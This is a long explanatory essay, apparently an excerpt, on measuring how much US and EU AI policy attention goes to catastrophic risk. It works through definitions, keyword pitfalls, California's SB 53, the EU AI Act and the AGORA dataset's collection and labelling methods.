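# Measuring the share of AI policy attention devoted to catastrophic risk

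## What a share of AI policy attention is and why people disagree about it

The share of AI policy attention devoted to catastrophic risk is the fraction of policymakers' and their advisers' work on AI that deals with the chance of AI causing or enabling harm on a very large scale. Researchers and advocates estimate it by taking a set of bills, hearings, reports or staff positions, deciding which of them concern catastrophic risk, and dividing their number by the total. People cite the results when they argue about whether policymakers neglect such risks or focus on them too much.

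*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists executive actions, legislation, regulations, agency guidance and standards as forms of AI policy in the United States. One can also count legislative hearings, national strategies, the think tank papers written to influence both, and the working hours of the staff who read and draft all of it.

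One week in September 2026 produced examples of several kinds of attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill requiring developers to build a human-activated "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. One senior Democrat liked the committee idea because it "would be a waste" for the lawmaker's own staff to spend time studying AI in depth if a committee could do it for them. Because staff time is scarce, how an office spends it is a plausible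 measure of what the office takes seriously.

Policy attention means a subject's presence in this output and in the working time spent producing it. Hung and colleagues call what they measure "documentary attention" because their 684 federal documents include proposals as well as measures in force.

### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes or enables harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two ways AI could lead to the most extreme harm, human extinction. The first is through accidents and misuse. For example, a model that explains how to make a pathogen gives expert knowledge to people who lacked it. The second is through an AI system that pursues goals that conflict with human interests and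 resists attempts to correct it. The usual policy term for this is loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Much of the worry concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Present harms are those that people already suffer. They include misinformation, loss of privacy, deepfakes that show politicians saying things they never said, and hiring tools that rank applicants from one group below equally qualified applicants from another.

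Policy documents often mix the two. *Advanced Technology* (2023), the transcript of a September 2023 hearing published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, includes warnings about both deepfakes and engineered pandemics. Gregory Allen, a think-tank researcher, described threats from cheap armed drones, cheaper development of pathogens, and forged video and audio. Jeff Alstott, of the research organization RAND Corporation, warned that advancing AI would eventually let "a lone actor" cause a pandemic that kills millions. The chair, Senator Maggie Hassan, had opened the hearing by saying that Congress had paid considerable attention to AI's risks to public safety but less to "so-called catastrophic risks", such as terrorists using AI to develop unconventional weapons.

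There is also no agreement on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Brundage's *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* lists a biological weapon that kills billions, a takeover by rogue AI, and stable global totalitarianism among the worst cases. It ranks terror attacks that "only" kill thousands or millions one step lower, though most people would call them catastrophes. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on both sides of the debate switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things. Two counts of attention to "catastrophic risk" can therefore measure different things.

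### The two opposed claims

According to one claim, other AI issues crowd catastrophic risk out. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, is a clear holder of it. "Most decision-makers are busy regulating bias and deepfakes", Segerie wrote in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), while AI companies openly race to build systems more capable than humans. Part of the evidence is a word count of 1,534 written submissions to the Global Dialogue, a United Nations consultation on AI governance:

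| Term | Submissions | Percentage of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 518 | 34 |
| Biorisk | 32 | 2 |
| Superintelligence | 15 | 1 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 15 | 1 |
| Takeover | 1 | 0.1 |

These figures count exact word matches. In a later note to the post, Segerie accepted that about 7% of the submissions raise loss-of-control concerns in some wording, but maintained that under 1% mention extinction or human disempowerment. The gap between one submission and 7% of them comes entirely from different counting criteria. Segerie also declares an interest, since CeSIA does the kind of advocacy that the post recommends funding.

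A year and a half earlier, the Center for AI Policy's *Hill Op-Ed* (2025) made the same argument with a simpler count. It criticized a report by the House of Representatives' bipartisan task force on AI because the word "catastrophic" appeared only once in 273 pages, in a footnote. The number is striking but is a weak measure of attention, since a chapter on engineered pandemics need not contain the word.

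The opposite claim is that talk of doomsday has crowded out attention to present harms. In September 2026, as the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, described existential risk as "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) argues that a decade of such warnings has also drawn investment to the frontier companies and made them more powerful.

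This complaint goes back at least to June 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues have since reconstructed the argument behind it. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame public debate around the future, and leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at future AI. A further premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does now. A count of bills can most directly test the effect on legislative proposals, because it is the only one of the four that concerns the make-up of legislation. Whether concern for one kind of risk displaces concern for the other is a separate question, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large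 Language Models* (2026) describes as contested.

The two claims could both be right, because they often concern different kinds of attention. Segerie is talking about what officials regulate, while Lennard is talking about what executives say and what the public hears. In the week that Solender described, many lawmakers made statements about extinction, but the AI-related bill that the Speaker of the House planned to bring to the floor dealt narrowly with data centers. Counting statements would have produced a very different share from counting floor votes.

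Agreeing on a number would not end the dispute either. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) answered the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before one can safely ignore it. Price wants policymakers to attend to both kinds of risk, but someone who accepts the rule and thinks extinction even slightly likely may find a share of 10% far too low. Marcus, who regards extinction by 2030 as a fantasy, could find the same 10% too high. A measurement can still correct either side's beliefs about where attention goes.

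### The share as a formula

Every count of this kind, however elaborate, computes some version of a weighted average:

S = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here S is the share, and i numbers the items in the corpus, which is the set of documents, speeches or people under study. cᵢ is 1 if item i is about catastrophic risk and 0 if it is not. wᵢ is the item's weight, or how much it counts relative to the others. Σ means "add up over all items", so the top of the fraction is the total weight of the items on catastrophic risk, and the bottom is the total weight of all items.

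Ten invented bills show how it works.

| i | Subject of the bill | cᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels on deepfakes in election advertising | 0 |
| 2 | Bias audits for hiring tools | 0 |
| 3 | Limits on companion chatbots for children | 0 |
| 4 | Electricity costs of data centers | 0 |
| 5 | AI training for federal employees | 0 |
| 6 | Health insurers' use of AI | 0 |
| 7 | Copyright in training data | 0 |
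| 8 | Protection of government AI systems against hackers | 0 |
| 9 | Tests of frontier models for help with biological weapons | 1 |
| 10 | A shutdown mechanism for frontier models | 1 |

If every bill has a weight of 1, S is 2/10, or 20%. That figure depends on four choices.

The share depends first on how a researcher defines catastrophic risk. A researcher who counts only bills about loss of control keeps bill 10 and drops bill 9, which halves the share to 10%. One who counts any bill about AI safety or security adds bill 8 and gets 30%.

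The choice of documents determines the denominator. Someone might reasonably treat bill 4 as energy policy and bill 5 as personnel policy. Excluding them reduces the corpus to eight bills and raises the share to 25%, although the amount written about catastrophic risk hasn't changed. The denominator can also be zero. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) quotes Paul Williams, the director of a policy group, complaining that the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no AI hearings for the next four months. If the schedule held, the share of that committee's AI hearings devoted to catastrophic risk would be undefined for that period.

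A person or a program then has to classify the texts. Suppose a researcher searches for the word "catastrophic" and only bill 10 contains it. The share falls to 10%, the same figure as under the loss-of-control definition, but that definition excluded bill 9 on purpose, while the search missed it by mistake. Mixed documents are hard to classify even for a careful reader. Only one of Allen's three threats at the 2023 hearing, the pathogens, plainly belongs in the category, so a score of 1 would overstate how much of the testimony was about catastrophic risk, and a score of 0 would ignore that part. A score in between would be more accurate, if the researcher can find a defensible way to set it.

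The weights matter most when a few items count for a lot. Suppose bill 1, on deepfakes, becomes law while the others stall, and the researcher counts a law as worth five bills. The weights now add up to 14, and the share is 2/14, or about 14%. If the shutdown bill had passed instead, the share would have been 6/14, or about 43%.

The choices also compound. If only the deepfake bill became law, using the loss-of-control definition and weighting laws more heavily gives a share of 1/14, about 7%. Using equal weights, the definition that includes any security bill, and the smaller corpus of eight gives 3/8, about 38%. A researcher could defend either figure, though both come from the same ten bills.

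### Attention is not protection

A share of policy attention is a proxy for effort, because drafting bills, calling witnesses and writing reports all leave records that can be counted. It doesn't measure how safe anyone is as a result, and it can mislead in either direction.

Low attention to a risk does not prove that people lack protection from it. Hung and colleagues caution that general laws, sector-specific rules, state measures and private standards may cover a risk that AI-specific federal documents barely mention. For instance, a general ban on biological weapons applies whether or not the maker used a chatbot, but a corpus of AI policy would normally leave it out.

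High attention also proves little. In the same study, most documents that mention a given risk spend no more than a few sentences on it. Even a law entirely about frontier AI may require little. California's SB 53 requires frontier companies to publish a safety and security policy, and a count of laws would assign it cᵢ = 1. Brundage objects that a company can satisfy that requirement with a "garbage" policy, and that nobody outside the company has to check whether it follows the policy.

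## What safety, security, frontier and systemic risk let in or leave out

To score a document as 1 or 0, a researcher has to decide where catastrophic risk begins and ends. There are three main ways to draw the line:

- The narrow definition covers loss of control only.
- The middle definition adds misuse that could cause mass casualties, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and other severe harm from frontier models.
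- The broad definition covers any text that uses the language of safety, security or dangerous capabilities.

Lawmakers usually write about "safety", "security", "frontier models" and "systemic risk" rather than catastrophic risk itself. Each of these terms covers some topics that have little to do with catastrophe and leaves out some that are relevant to it.

### Six provisions under the three definitions

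Real laws show the differences most clearly, and the six below all come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive. AGORA is a dataset of AI laws, bills and other governance documents kept at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its annotators read each document and decide which of 77 labels apply, as Arnold, Schiff and colleagues explained in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*.

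AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of SB 53, the California law that requires frontier companies to publish their safety policies. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that evade human control.

Congress passed the other five provisions in defense legislation, mostly the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly law that sets US defense policy. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for AI that approaches artificial general intelligence. Most of the committee's work concerns forecasting, adoption and foreign rivals, but it must also assess whether humans could override such systems. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1069* (2024) orders two reviews of the military's defenses against biological threats, and one of the nine required elements mentions AI.

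Two provisions concern the Artificial Intelligence Security Center at the National Security Agency. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504* establishes the center and requires it to write guidance on countering techniques for manipulating AI systems or extracting information about them. A year later, AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* added a requirement to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The last provision, Section 246 of a defense act, calls for a report on software that lets weapons keep working without a GPS signal. Its text is in AGORA's *Report on Autonomy Integration in Major Weapon Systems*.

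| Provision | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: catastrophic risk from frontier models | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Section 1535: committee on future AI | In part | In part | Yes |
| Section 1069: biodefense reviews | No | In part | Yes |
| Section 6601: protecting advanced AI from theft | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Section 6504: AI Security Center | No | No | Yes |
| Section 246: weapons without GPS | No | No | Only by AGORA's label |

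If one relevant clause is enough to count a provision, the share is 2 of 6 (33%) under the narrow definition, 3 or 4 of 6 (50% or 67%) under the middle one, and up to 6 of 6 under the broad one. If catastrophic risk has to be a provision's main subject, no provision meets the narrow definition and only SB 53 meets the middle one. These are borderline cases, not a sample, so the percentages can't be generalized to Congress. But they show that a definition needs a rule for mixed documents as well as a list of risks.

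### Safety

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET group that runs AGORA, examines 147 AI-related provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. "Safety" was the third most common risk label, after "security" and "reliability". The label applies when a document deals with an AI system's possible harm to human life, health, property or the environment. The observatory's two examples are provisions to keep military systems operating autonomously where GPS doesn't work (matching Section 246) and a review of methods to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks (matching Section 1069).

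Only the biological example is obviously linked to mass casualties. A weapon that loses its GPS signal might hurt someone, but that problem is closer to what AGORA calls reliability, which means that a system performs normally under expected conditions.

The label also sets no minimum scale of harm. AGORA distinguishes risk factors, which are properties of a system such as bias or insecurity, from harms, which are their consequences. Its label for harm to physical health or safety covers even a single injury, and Arnold and colleagues give the example of a clinical test of a device that detects lesions in the gut. The observatory's examples of this harm include a study of how AI affects children's cognitive development. A count of all documents with either label would include those on medical devices and child development along with those on pandemics.

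Searching for the word "safety" produces yet another set. Section 1069 has AGORA's safety label, but neither "safety" nor "security" appears in its text. The relevant clause is a request for the methods the Pentagon uses "to address biological attacks with emerging artificial intelligence and cyber capabilities". The wording leaves unclear whether the attackers or the defenders have the AI. The observatory read the clause as being about AI-enabled attacks. If it instead means that the Pentagon should use AI to stop ordinary attacks, the provision is about adopting AI and falls outside the middle definition.

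In European texts, "safety" also has a meaning from product regulation. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a "safety component" as a part that performs a safety function in a product or AI system, or whose failure endangers people or property. A keyword count of "safety" in European documents would therefore include rules about components of ordinary machinery.

Annotator labels and keyword searches also cover different parts of a document. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* limits annotators to operative text, the part of a law with practical effect. SB 53 opens with findings that name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A keyword search would count those findings, while an annotator would skip them and rely on the definitions and duties that follow. Both methods give SB 53 the same result, but a bill that warned of catastrophe in its preamble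 and then only funded a scholarship program would get a 1 from the search and a 0 from the annotator.

### Security

"Security" was the most common risk label in the observatory's analysis, probably because most of the 147 provisions came from defense acts. Documents with this label cover topics from the weaknesses of military AI systems to the whole AI supply chain, and more than half address cybersecurity. A researcher who treated every security document as catastrophic-risk policy would count Section 1515 of the FY2025 NDAA, which orders an evaluation of products that protect the Defense Department's mobile devices from cyberattacks.

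A separate classification supports this. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to rate AGORA's documents against the repository's list of risks, and found that attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security were among the risks covered by the most documents.

A keyword search for "security" does not distinguish national security from the security of AI systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists 37 AI-related sections in the FY2026 NDAA. One sets up a working group to strengthen supply chains for small drones, and another removes AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from Defense Department systems. Both are security policy in the everyday sense, but neither is mainly about a catastrophe caused by AI. The search can also match by accident, as in Section 1535, where "security" appears only in a committee member's job title, Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence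 and Security.

Excluding all security provisions would also be a mistake. AGORA's only risk labels for Section 6601 are "security" and "cybersecurity", which a provision on office computers might also get. But a state that steals an advanced model can run it without the developer's monitoring and can try to remove its safeguards. SB 53 treats such theft as part of catastrophic risk, since it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Classifying a security provision therefore requires knowing what it protects. Section 6504 and Section 6601 concern the same office, and a search for "AI security" would match both, but only Section 6601, which covers guidance on theft, has a good case for inclusion under the middle definition.

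### Frontier

"Frontier" describes a class of models rather than a kind of harm, so a bill on the electricity use of frontier models would match the word even if it had nothing to do with catastrophe. In Section 1535, "frontier" appears once, in a list of technologies that the committee should forecast, near neuromorphic computing (chips modeled on the brain).

Legal definitions of the class also differ. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU AI Act's definitions use "high-impact capabilities" instead, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the European threshold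 but below the Californian one. A count of documents about "frontier models" that followed each jurisdiction's definition would therefore use a wider category for Europe.

A fixed number also becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, because models behind the frontier will exceed it. SB 53 addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027. According to the law's findings, models from smaller companies, or ones behind the frontier, may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. A law about those models would fall under the middle definition only because of the harm it addressed, such as a biological attack, and a search for "frontier" might miss it.

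An earlier version of California's SB 53, which a State Assembly committee analyzed, defined catastrophic risk in terms of a "large developer" and a "foundation model". The enacted version uses "frontier developer" and "frontier model" instead. The basic concern was the same in both, but a search for "frontier" would match only the later definition.

### Systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk usually means the risk that an entire financial system will collapse. The EU AI Act defines it differently, with three conditions. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning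 the companies that build on a model and the people who use their products.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't require deaths or set a minimum amount of damage. The examples in the Act's introductory text include major accidents and chemical or biological weapons, but also false or discriminatory content. The term therefore covers much of both catastrophic risk and present harms.

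The 2025 Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act, has a shorter list. As CSET summarizes it, providers must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

One of the four risks meets the narrow definition. The weapons and cyber risks clearly meet the middle definition, and manipulation does only if its effects are severe enough. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI, notes that providers must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, including harm to democratic processes. The code is therefore mostly about catastrophic risk if a researcher classifies only the four listed risks, but it covers a wide range of social problems if the researcher includes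 all the risks providers must look for.

Academic usage is wider still. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adopted the Act's definition and asked which risks the literature describes in those terms. They started with 1,781 documents, selected 86 and sorted the risks into 13 categories:

| Roughly matches one of the Code's four risks | Has no counterpart among the four |
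|---|---|
| Control | Democracy |
| Warfare (nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons) | Discrimination |
| Security (including cyber warfare) | Economy |
| Information | Environment |
| | Fundamental rights |
| | Governance |
| | Harms to non-humans |
| | Irreversible change |
| | Power |

Some of the categories on the right could still be catastrophic. For example, an extreme concentration of military power might count as severe harm from frontier models. But discrimination is a present harm, so if legislators wrote more about bias and called it a systemic risk, a count based on this taxonomy would rise while attention to catastrophe stayed the same.

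Uuk and colleagues cover a broad range of risks partly because they meant to describe the literature and didn't judge how plausible the risks were. Their search terms, which included "societal impact" as well as "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", also help explain the breadth. In a trial of these phrases, the reviewers judged only about a quarter of 576 results relevant.

"Systemic risk" is both too broad and too narrow as a keyword. A count based on it would include a bill about trading algorithms and financial stability but miss SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control without using the phrase.

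### The legal definition of catastrophic risk in California

SB 53 comes closest to writing the middle definition into law. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's creation, storage, use or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

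- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the harm threshold and one of the three kinds of behavior. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the threshold as "50 or more" and lists the three kinds of behavior as alternatives to it. On that reading, a model that slipped out of its developer's control and harmed nobody would qualify, although it would not under the statute. A codebook (the written rules for assigning texts to categories) based on the summary would therefore define a wider category than the legislature enacted.

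The act also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful activity of the federal government. The last exclusion removes most military uses of AI, including those that Section 1535 is about. The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up gradually, even if the total is enormous.

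The threshold could easily have been different, since the draft that the Assembly committee analyzed set it at more than 100 people. Other definitions differ much more, as the comparison below shows. It includes the definition in Chin (2025), *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, an attempt to map how six kinds of AI catastrophe could happen.

| Source | Term | Scale of harm |
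|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | One death is enough |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident caused by loss of control | One death or bodily injury is enough |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | For example, several million deaths |

Chin's category is stricter than California's about the size of the harm, but it covers more kinds of risk, including environmental risk, geopolitical risk and a gradual loss of control. An AI-assisted chemical attack that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but fall far short of Chin's example. Severe environmental damage from AI could fit Chin's definition and not California's.

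### How new names break a time series

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A British document that mentions safety only through the institute's name would now match a search for "security" but not one for "safety". Suppose a government publishes 60 AI documents a year, of which 50 contain the word "safety" only in the institute's name and 10 discuss safety itself. After the renaming, matches for "safety" drop from 60 to 10 even if the documents cover the same subjects as before. A search that accepts either word still finds all 60, so the renaming distorts a count based on the broad definition less than a count of "AI safety" alone.

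The same problem affects comparisons between countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists staff of the "AI Security Institute (UK)" and the "Korea AI Safety Institute" among its contributors. Of the two, only the Korean body would match a search for "safety institute".

A search term can also match an organization's name when it would not match the rest of the text. AGORA's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) has "safety" in its full title only because the International Network of AI Safety Institutes issued it. The match is useful because the statement concerns the risks of advanced AI, but it depends on the network's choice of name.

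The American change is harder to handle. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026. Until then the word had been rare, and a fairly good sign that a text dealt with AI far beyond human ability. In Segerie's count of submissions to the UN consultation, only 1% used it. Under the order, it could appear in agency texts about any kind of AI, such as a memo on invoice-processing software.

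Suppose an agency publishes 100 AI documents a year and two of them are about superintelligence in the older sense. Before the order, a search for "superintelligence" or "super intelligence" gives a share of 2%. If the agency adopts the new name everywhere and its subjects stay the same, the share jumps to 100%. If the search covers only the one-word spelling, the share might instead fall to zero. A researcher who builds the corpus by searching for "artificial intelligence" could also lose documents from the denominator if they use only the new term. The real effect will probably be smaller, because agencies may not comply fully and will still quote statutes that say "artificial intelligence".

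The order binds federal agencies, but not Congress, the states or think tanks. A chart comparing their use of the word could therefore show a sudden rise in agencies' attention to superintelligence when only their vocabulary had changed. One remedy is to remove the names of institutions before searching and to treat "Super Intelligence" as a synonym for AI in agency documents issued after the order. Annotators who classify by content would avoid most of the problem if their codebook included the new meaning.

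### The case for counting broadly and the case for counting narrowly

The main reason to count broadly is that the same policy measure can reduce several risks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, weapons, democratic processes and discrimination. They rated 27 measures and considered many of them feasible and effective against various systemic risks. The three that stood out were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits of models before release, and risk assessments before release.

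An audit requirement might never mention catastrophe, but an auditor who gets access to a model to check for discrimination could also test whether it helps with making pathogens, if the audit's scope allowed it. The requirement would score 0 under the narrow definition, which would understate what policymakers had done. The survey recorded opinions about effectiveness rather than results, so it supports this argument but does not prove it.

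Some measures help against one risk but do little about another. Chin lists customer identity checks among the measures against intentional misuse. These checks might stop a terrorist from getting help with a weapon, but they would not stop a model from evading its own developer. For risks that come from the AI itself, Chin lists better visibility into what AI agents are doing and the development of AI that doesn't act on its own. A government could do a lot about misuse without taking either of those measures, and only a narrow count would show this.

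The broad category also contains so much cybersecurity that its share can rise while attention to loss of control falls. Suppose that 40 of 100 bills in one year concern cybersecurity and two concern loss of control, for a broad share of 42%. If 50 of 100 bills concern cybersecurity the next year and none concerns loss of control, the broad share rises to 50%. Companies and agencies already lose money to hackers, so they have their own reasons to pay for protection. They have less reason to prepare for a catastrophe that has not happened yet, and people who worry about neglect are usually asking about that kind of preparation.

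A narrow count rests on very few documents. Among the six provisions above, the narrow share is 33% if the clause about human override in Section 1535 counts and 17% if it does not. With numbers this small, a researcher would do better to publish the counts under all three definitions and list the documents in each. Readers could then see how much of the gap between the broad and middle figures came from ordinary cybersecurity, and how much of the middle figure was about misuse.

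## Which documents are counted and how much each one weighs

Even with a fixed definition, the share depends on which documents a researcher includes in the corpus and how much each one counts. Several analyses of US policy use AGORA as their corpus, so how its staff collect and divide documents affects all their results.

### How AGORA's staff collect and label documents

A law, standard or other governance document qualifies for AGORA only if it deals "directly and substantively" with how people develop, deploy or use AI. Arnold and colleagues explain that AGORA's staff search official sources, such as Congress's legislation website, as well as other organizations' trackers and researchers' informal lists. A screener then decides whether each document is in scope. A law on autonomous vehicles can qualify even if it never uses the words "artificial intelligence", but a bill that mentions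 AI only in passing does not.

The screener records the title, date and status, and usually divides the text into segments. An annotator then assigns the labels, and a validator reviews the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the annotator. Arnold and colleagues tested this process by giving 21 documents to two separate annotator-validator pairs. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders always agree. The overall score was 0.83, but scores for individual labels ranged from 0.43 to 1. A share based on one of the lowest-scoring labels could change a lot if a different pair labeled the documents.

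Screening had no such double check. As of 2024, when the paper appeared, one person decided whether each document was in scope, so the denominator of a share computed from AGORA was checked less than the numerator.

According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's documentation, a language model now drafts the summaries, while people still assign the labels. Staff now publish a record as soon as a screener accepts it, so the dataset includes documents that nobody has labeled yet. If annotators have finished 60 of 100 records and found six about catastrophic risk, the share is 10% of the finished records, but a researcher who divides by all 100 gets 6%. The dataset flags unfinished records so that users can remove them.

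The collection has also changed as it has grown. In July 2024 it had 168 fully annotated documents, of which 140 were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. By March 2026 it had more than 1,000 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that classifies them by risk. Most are now government proposals, whereas AGORA's staff first concentrated on adopted policies. The staff's priorities could therefore create an apparent shift toward proposals when an old release is compared with a new one, such as version 1.30.0 of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026). Comparing years within a single release is safer.

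### General laws, stray mentions and other languages

AGORA excludes general laws that apply to AI without addressing it directly. It leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, but would include a regulation applying that act to discriminatory AI. Arnold and colleagues chose this rule because the set of general laws that bear on AI is "potentially unbounded". Without such a limit, a researcher could lower the share by adding securities and civil rights laws to the denominator, or raise it by adding laws on pathogens and nuclear material.

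Hung and colleagues point out that AGORA may also be missing some national security documents because they are classified. If governments deal with AI-enabled weapons or the theft of models partly in secret, the share measured in public documents understates their attention to catastrophic risk.

Other researchers use keywords to decide which documents to count. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) collected 1,804 state and federal bills for *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union. One mention of "artificial intelligence" qualified a bill. Terms such as "facial recognition" and "frontier model" had to appear at least four times in total, or often enough relative to the bill's length. This rule excluded an Arizona bill on pornography that mentioned facial recognition once, but included a Texas resolution congratulating a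 high school team on winning an agricultural contest. Each irrelevant document enlarges the denominator and slightly lowers the measured share of catastrophic risk.

Language also affects which documents are counted. Pham and colleagues left out bills from Puerto Rico, which are generally in Spanish. More than 20 of these bills concern AI, covering subjects such as explicit images, schools and a government AI officer. None of those subjects involves catastrophic risk, so including the bills would probably lower the share a little. The researchers also did not search for the abbreviation "AI", because "ai" is a word in Hawaiian and "AI/AN" often stands for American Indian and Alaska Native.

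The language and origin of documents matter much more for international claims. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns against treating patterns in AGORA as representative of the world, since most documents in AGORA are in English and come from the United States.

### Omnibus laws

The yearly defense authorization act is a typical omnibus law: it combines provisions on many subjects, most of them unrelated to AI. AGORA's screeners enter its AI-related sections as separate documents. Section 1069, the biodefense provision with a single clause on AI, therefore counts as one document, the same as all of California's SB 53.

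Splitting laws into separate documents changes the corpus a great deal. Of the 147 congressional documents that the Emerging Technology Observatory analyzed, 111 came from defense authorization acts and 36 came from 19 other laws. Congress passed five defense authorization acts in that period, so those acts account for 76% of the documents but only 21% of the 24 laws. The observatory calls the documents "147 AI-related laws" in its second article on the same data, so a reader could easily think that Congress passed 147 separate laws.

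Many of these sections deal with routine military or intelligence matters, such as the logistics of aerial refueling, and splitting adds them all to the denominator. Splitting also picks up relevant sections that could be missed if a very long law were treated as one document. Suppose a defense act has 20 sections on AI, and one of them concerns loss of control. If each section is a document, the share is 5%. If the whole act is one document, the share is 0% when only its main subject counts and 100% when one relevant section is enough.

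The Comparative Agendas Project is a network of political scientists who track what governments work on. Its *Public Law Titles Codebook* divides large laws into titles, their main divisions, and treats each title as a small law. Pham and colleagues removed about 89 budget bills entirely and cut each bill of more than 5,000 words down to its opening and the passages around their keywords. This left an average of 23% of the text of the 245 long bills.

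### Companion bills, copies and failed proposals

Members of Congress often introduce the same bill in both the House and the Senate. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, a list of federal bills from the think tank American Action Forum, has a column for these companion bills, so a researcher can merge each pair.

Bills copied from another state or an earlier year are harder to find. Pham and colleagues compared their bills, sentence by sentence, with three model bills, which are templates that companies or interest groups write for legislators. They flagged a bill as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten sentences of a model. The Congressional Research Service has a tool that finds similar text in bills from earlier Congresses or inside longer legislation, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2026). Such a tool could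 catch a proposal that appears twice in a corpus, as a bill and as a section of a defense act.

Whether to merge copies depends on what the researcher wants to know. If ten states copy a bill on frontier models, there is only one policy idea, but legislators in ten states have taken it up. A researcher measuring attention therefore has good reason to count all ten.

Failed proposals are also worth counting, as Hung and colleagues do, because someone had to draft and promote them. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, so a count of proposals may reflect what individual members want to be seen doing more than what the legislature is willing to adopt.

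Mixing proposed and enacted provisions also complicates dates. Hung and colleagues select documents by the date of their last major activity, and one provision they cite, on flood forecasting, took 664 days to go from proposal to enactment. In a chart based on the date of last activity, the provision would move to a later year once it passed, and the count for the earlier year would fall. AGORA records the proposal date separately, so researchers can avoid this.

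### One label per document or several

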